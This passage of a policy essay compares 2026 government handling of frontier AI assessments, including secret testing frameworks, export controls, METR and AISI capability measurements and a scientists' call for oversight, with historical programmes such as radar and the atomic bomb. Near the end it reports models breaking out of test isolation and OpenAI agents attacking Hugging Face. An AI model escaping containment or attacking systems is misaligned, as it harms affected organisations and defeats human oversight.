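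Officials hid the rules from many of the people who might have to follow them, whereas secrecy in the Manhattan Project was about hiding technology from an enemy. A small developer without contacts in Washington could not easily prepare for a review. Members of Congress could not check whether officials had treated two companies alike, and several senators wrote to the administration asking for information.

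The framework also depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", as one of Axios's sources put it, adding that China did not care about that. The framework reportedly places no limit on open models, which anyone can download, after their release. Testing American models before release could therefore give defenders some warning, but it could not stop a Chinese company from releasing a model with similar abilities.

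### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, where he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable.

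Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its reported charter gives it 120 days to report to Trump on matters that include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Members include Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Sacks, who helped to stop the May signing, is an outside participant.

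The report is due on about 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or about ten days later if they run from the force's first meeting, which took place in the week of 12 October. RedState (2026), a conservative news site, reported that the members adopted the charter at that meeting and asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. Clayton said they had also agreed how to follow up the accord with the companies. Two Democratic members of Congress were unimpressed, and one of them, Lori Trahan, objected that Congress had not authorised the force.

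| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of Mythos and meeting with the banks | 7 April | 0 |
| Cancelled signing | 21 May | 44 |
| Executive order | 2 June | 56 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | 66 |
| End of the export controls | 30 June | 84 |
| Testing framework finished | Early August | About 120 |
| Voluntary accord | 29 September | 175 |
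| Super Intelligence Force announced | 4 October | 180 |

In the historical cases, a review usually came before the large commitment. In this case, the government used its strongest power, export controls, on day 66 and announced a broad review on day 180. Export controls can be a sensible emergency measure because officials can lift them if they prove unnecessary, and here officials lifted them after 18 days. But without an earlier review, officials had to improvise the test that Anthropic needed to pass.

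The Trump administration had started another AI programme in a much more orderly way. In November 2025 Trump signed an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, directing the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for scientific research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 research challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform. One department was in charge, and its deadlines were public. The task was also politically easier, because a research platform gives laboratories and companies something to use, whereas a testing body may tell a company to wait.

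### Flexible response, hidden licensing or policy by telephone

The White House has presented its approach as practical. A spokeswoman called the June order "common-sense", LaCasse reports. On this view, officials responded to each problem as it arose, and a slower, more formal system would have delayed useful models. The dates partly support this view, since the government warned the banks within a day and cleared GPT-5.6 in less than two weeks.

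Flexibility works only if officials can judge the danger. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said Trump's officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, he called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. His criticism is partisan and a little too sweeping, because the government had tested Fable's safeguards with Anthropic before the launch. Still, its own testing had not given it a settled view of how much a jailbreak mattered.

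Other critics think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, on the left, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both make this argument and cite Fable and GPT-5.6. Their best evidence is a statement by the official quoted by Fortune that any future model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's order, which says that nothing in its section on testing authorises a compulsory licence. The Commerce Department did not strictly break that promise, because it used a separate export-control power that the order did not change.

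The Center overstates its evidence when it says Trump has "assumed control" over the release of frontier models. It had two clear cases from one summer, and OpenAI agreed to a request. But a company may find a hidden licensing system harder to deal with than an open one, which normally has published standards and usually some way to appeal. Anthropic said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

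Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that AI policy instead depended on whom Trump had spoken to last. They warned that, without an orderly process, an emergency would lead to overreach, and the export controls followed 17 days later. They treated the order as cancelled, but Trump signed it a week after they wrote. The calls had delayed it by 12 days and shortened the review period.

Access to the White House could lead to looser or tighter control. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg helped delay a voluntary review, and Jassy's warning helped bring about a ban. In 1941 Bush went straight to Roosevelt while Compton's committee was still checking the science. In June 2026 Anthropic saw the demonstration against its model but had no independent body to appeal to before the ban took effect.

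The interpretations overlap, but licensing best describes the events of June and July, and private approaches help explain why officials acted when they did. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the combination as a series of company-by-company interventions without clear rules. The framework finished in August may have replaced these with a consistent procedure, but while it remains secret, a company made to wait cannot tell whether officials are following a rule or making an exception.

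## Which conditions hold for AI capability assessments

British and American officials received several alarming assessments of AI in 2026 and responded to some within days. But the conditions that helped the radar and atomic bomb programmes in 1935 and 1941 may not apply to AI, because governments paid for those programmes and owned the results, whereas companies build and own frontier models. Writing in 2022, Ord treated the history of the bomb as a related case to learn from rather than a guide to follow. He expected technologies such as AI to differ from the bomb because they were not weapons, the world was not on the brink of total war, and companies might compete where nations once had.

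### Figures a minister can use

The MAUD Committee's figures for a bomb's size, power, cost and completion date were inaccurate, but they still helped ministers decide. Ord calculates that running the American plants cost about $97 million per uranium bomb, 70 times the committee's estimate.

AI assessments rarely contain such figures. METR, an American research non-profit, produces the best-known measure of progress, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives a model the same tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone. The people METR times are also more like new hires than experienced employees.

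AISI measures hacking ability in a similar way. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A minister cannot tell what to buy or forbid from such a figure, even if it rises to 16 hours. A closer equivalent of the MAUD figures would be the number of hospital networks that an unskilled attacker could break into with a given model, the cost of protecting them and the deadline for doing so.

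AISI's "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks, come a little closer to this. One requires a 32-step attack, which a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The researchers say their results do not show how well models would do against defended systems.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company and reported on 5 November that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using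 AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval includes 2, so the measurement can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it has. A threshold is much more useful if whoever sets it also specifies how certain the measurement has to be.

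### Quick tests on somebody else's model

AI assessors have a quick test, which the uranium committees lacked. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, including setup and checks for cheating. Watson-Watt and Wilkins took two weeks to go from their memorandum to the field test at Daventry.

The RAF owned the bomber that flew at Daventry, but the owner of an AI model can refuse to let anyone test it, and a government can ask the owner to refuse. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the White House asked Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies not to give AISI their new models before release, and that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The request probably explains the refusal that Ed Davey raised in Parliament in September, which looked at the time like Anthropic's own choice.

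By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as giving American developers more freedom to cooperate with Britain, though cooperation remains voluntary.

Testers may also get access only to public models and miss progress in unreleased ones. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that staff were using such models to speed up their research. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the recent acceleration is visible only when these internal models are included. A government that tested only public models in October could reasonably have concluded that progress had not sped up.

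### What changes during a review

AI models improve while a committee is studying them. The critical mass of uranium-235, by contrast, stayed the same during the 15 months the MAUD Committee took, so each new measurement could bring the estimate closer to the true value.

If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows 13-fold during a 15-month review (3.75 doublings). It grows about 1.4-fold in the 56 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and President Trump's executive order (just under half a doubling).

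The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated it at eight months for hacking tasks, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, got 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks, METR (2026) calculated 89 days in January using models released since 2024, 131 days counting from 2023, and 196 days counting from 2019.

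| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 15 months | Growth in 56 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 3.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Lyptus, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months | 6.2 times | 1.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.1 times | 1.3 times |
| AISI's reading of METR's software data, with Mythos | 4 months | 13 times | 1.4 times |
| METR, software since 2024 | 89 days | 35 times | 1.5 times |

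By any of these estimates, a review as long as the MAUD Committee's would be badly out of date by the time it finished. The delay before Trump's order mattered little by itself, since measured capability grew by about half at most in that time. At the four-month rate, measured capability would roughly double in the 120 days that Trump gave his Super Intelligence Force to report.

None of the doubling times is very reliable. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected an error that had affected its results. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Both organisations were running out of tasks that the best models could not do. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. It has since added much longer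 ones, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difficulty is growing.

Forecasts go out of date quickly too. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very rough, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

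Ministers can also receive old figures. According to ITPro, Burnham's 30 November warning to MPs was based on research in which AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and then of under five. The later estimate dated from February, so at that rate nearly two more doublings would have passed by the time he spoke.

Delay makes some findings less useful than others. If testers show that a model can already break into a certain kind of network, later models will probably be able to do it too, so the finding remains useful until defenders change the network. A finding that no model can do something yet is likely to become outdated. If time horizons double every four months and a model would need one ten times longer to be dangerous, the finding would hold for about 13 months. If the model needed one only twice as long, it would hold for four. Testers could put an expiry date on each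 reassuring result, which would give officials the kind of fixed review that the swine flu programme lacked.

### Longer tasks and greater danger

Danger does not necessarily rise 13-fold when task length does. It might rise suddenly when a model can complete the last step of an attack, or hardly at all if defenders use the same model to repair their systems first. The increase in task length shows how quickly a measurement goes out of date, but not when a government has to act.

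Models may also do worse in real work than in tests. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the forecasts with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI, and found that models handled much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks implied. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

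Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that a time horizon describes what AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence about hacking, because an attacker can try thousands of targets and needs only a few successes. Naam also used little data from Anthropic, which had released less than OpenAI, and METR found a marked acceleration when it investigated Anthropic.

METR's newer tests support part of his argument. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train models on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but they cannot easily do this for judgement. An assessment based only on tasks with checkable answers may therefore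 exaggerate how close AI is to doing research without people.

### Access for people with something to sell

Direct access to heads of government is common, but most of the people who have it run AI companies. The executives who met Sunak in 2023, telephoned Trump in May 2026 or spoke to Burnham that November all had a commercial stake in what the government did next, whereas Cherwell had no financial interest in a uranium plant when he advised Churchill. The executives also know their models better than almost anyone else, so a leader would be foolish to ignore them.

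Many governments lack somebody without that stake who can explain an assessment and say what to do about it. Participants in discussions organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a shortage of "translation capacity" between AI companies and government. They said the advanced capabilities were in private companies, while under-resourced public bodies had to oversee them and respond to any crisis. Britain has filled some of this gap with AISI, which can test a model and brief the prime minister.

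Translating an expert assessment includes asking what the scientist means by "conservative", because a minister who asks for a conservative forecast could get either of two opposite ones. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Toby Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers used "conservative" to mean assuming slow progress, while safety experts meant assuming fast progress.

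Scientists can also be useful on non-technical questions. After his meeting with Roosevelt in October 1941, Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder than the politicians about what the bomb would do to the world. He would have asked them for written advice that the government was free to ignore. AI scientists face no such general ban, but the best informed often work for the companies whose products the government is judging.

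### Secrets that companies hold

In 1942, Vannevar Bush and a few others in the American government could see the whole atomic bomb project while keeping it secret from the public. With AI, the company that trains a model usually knows the most about it, and officials have to ask the company for information. The secrecy that helped Bush therefore puts these officials at a disadvantage.

METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that a company can give assessors inside access and still control what the public sees. Anthropic invited METR in, arranged interviews and supplied internal test scores and data on how it trained its models. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this figure from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR admitted that readers therefore had to trust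 its judgement more than they should. In 1941, by contrast, American reviewers could read the MAUD Committee's reports and question James Chadwick in person.

Companies may have good reasons for such cuts, since a full account could help competitors or thieves. The American government made similar cuts in August 1945 when it released the Smyth report, which told the public a great deal about the bomb but left out some details. For the second edition, officials deleted a sentence about a problem that could stop a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two editions and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

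Based on the history of Soviet spying, Ord expects important ideas to leak between about two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos. A company that planned to get ahead and work on safety later might find that its rivals had caught up by then. He therefore wants research on safety and control to proceed alongside research on capabilities.

Ord's advice is sensible, but the range is very wide. At a doubling time of four months, a two-year lead would be six doublings, which is large. He also concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual help from communist sympathisers, though he suspects spying will continue to work.

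### Priority over private chips and staff

A company does not need a wartime AAA priority rating to build a frontier model, because it buys the chips and hires the staff with its own money. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American national income at its peak in 1944, so it had to compete openly with other war programmes. Governments can now get new AI capabilities without authorising such a programme, but as a result they lack an easy way to direct the same chips and staff towards testing or defence.

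Skilled people are probably the scarcest resource. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, but Ord points out that no country could have found many more first-rate scientists during the war, whatever it paid. AISI and its American counterpart compete with AI companies for researchers.

Computing power affects what testers find. For its time-horizon tests, AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes results comparable, but AISI says the results understate what models can do. In its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would probably do better with more. A testing body with too little computing power might therefore clear a model that an attacker with more could use to do serious harm. A rule reserving some of each company's computing power for official tests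 would help an assessor more than a wartime priority rating would.

### Rivalry and the wrong race

Fear of Germany gave the Allies a reason to build an atomic bomb quickly. A similar fear of China gives the United States a reason to build AI quickly, but it makes it harder to approve the testing and restraint that most AI assessments call for. Trump mentioned the American lead over China when he postponed his order on voluntary tests.

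The rival may not be racing, either. The German army had given up on an atomic bomb by 1942, and the Soviet missiles that American analysts feared in 1958 did not exist. Soviet leaders made a similar mistake after President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. They assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

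State programmes are hard to stop once they have begun. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb project. He was the only scientist there to do so, although many had joined because they feared a German bomb. To avoid this, a government should look for evidence of a rival's programme before starting its own. Signs might include large purchases of chips, unusual spending, or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing.

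Better information can speed up a race as well as slow it. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its project in 1942 if it had known what the Americans were doing. But in 1943, American scientists started working out how to poison an enemy's food with radioactive material because they didn't know what Germany was doing and feared it might do this first. Ord leaves open which effect is usually stronger. For AI, the answer probably depends on whether the rival is actually close.

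### Preparing before the evidence is clear

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, published proposals for governments unsure how seriously to take forecasts of self-improving AI. AI company employees had just called on governments to "pace" development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, but they argued that their preferred form of it would be impossible without preparation.

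The government would specify in advance how much automation of AI research was likely to pose severe risks. It would then give any company that crossed this threshold incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. The threshold would provide the connection that is now missing between a measurement and a decision, and the incentives would give the state some influence over how companies use their chips and staff.

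Fist and colleagues applied five tests to their recommendations. A measure should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or clearly useful even if the danger never appears. It should not penalise the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. The table matches their seven areas to the conditions that AI assessments lack.

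| Area | Purpose | Condition it would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how far companies have automated AI research | Government knowledge of what companies know |
| State capacity | Help officials understand and respond | People who can judge an assessment |
| Risk management | Prepare a strategy for automated research | A plan ready before an alarm |
| Verification | Let parties that distrust each other check an agreement | Evidence about what rivals are doing |
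| Resilience | Help society withstand and recover from disruption | More time, because a late response would do less harm |
| Competition with China | Extend the American lead | More time, if the lead lasts |
| Diplomacy | Keep international cooperation possible | Restraint that rivals share |

A government that requires measures to be worthwhile even if the danger never appears can prepare them without committing to use them, as Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have done with the swine flu vaccine. For AI, it could hire testers and agree thresholds now, and decide about restrictions later.

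The transparency proposals are weaker. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how fast AI is automating their research, but they would not make this compulsory. They would reserve legal requirements mainly for risk management, and point to two bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would also cover internal models. Without such a law, a company could withhold the figures an outside assessor most needed.

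The proposals on China could also work against those on verification and diplomacy. A longer American lead might give the government time to manage the risks, but China could see the effort to extend that lead as proof of a race. The extra time would be useful only if companies used it to work on safety rather than to get further ahead.

### The scientists' letter and LeCun's objection

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of hacking. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set standards for containing models and keep a register of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists thought voluntary commitments were not enough, and wanted companies to keep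 frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

A University of Toronto professor said that models breaking out of isolation during tests had directly prompted the scientists' letter calling for international oversight of advanced AI models, according to the Russian report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The letter was a response to incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July.

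Comparable figures from the register would help officials judge whether incidents were becoming more common or more serious. With independent oversight, the company would no longer be the only judge of its own tests. Ord's history gives a good reason for this. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues did more calculations and decided that it could not, but secrecy prevented any outside review. Ord would have asked one separate team to study the problem independently and another to make the strongest case against going ahead.

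Experts can make large mistakes about a technology they invented. Teller's colleagues were right about the atmosphere, but in 1954 a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the power that scientists at Los Alamos had predicted, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute nothing to the explosion.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential threat from AI. He may well be right about many of them, since several involved test environments that companies had failed to isolate properly. But bad engineering is also a reason for containment standards, just as faulty boilers were a reason for boiler inspections. His objection is a stronger argument against using these incidents to justify limits on model capabilities.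 A register that described the causes of incidents in enough detail would help test his view.

Politicians disagreed about whether a new body was needed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was discussing an international council on technological stability. Any such body would need the American government's cooperation to oversee tests at American companies, and Washington had lifted its block on Britain's testers only two days before the scientists published their letter.
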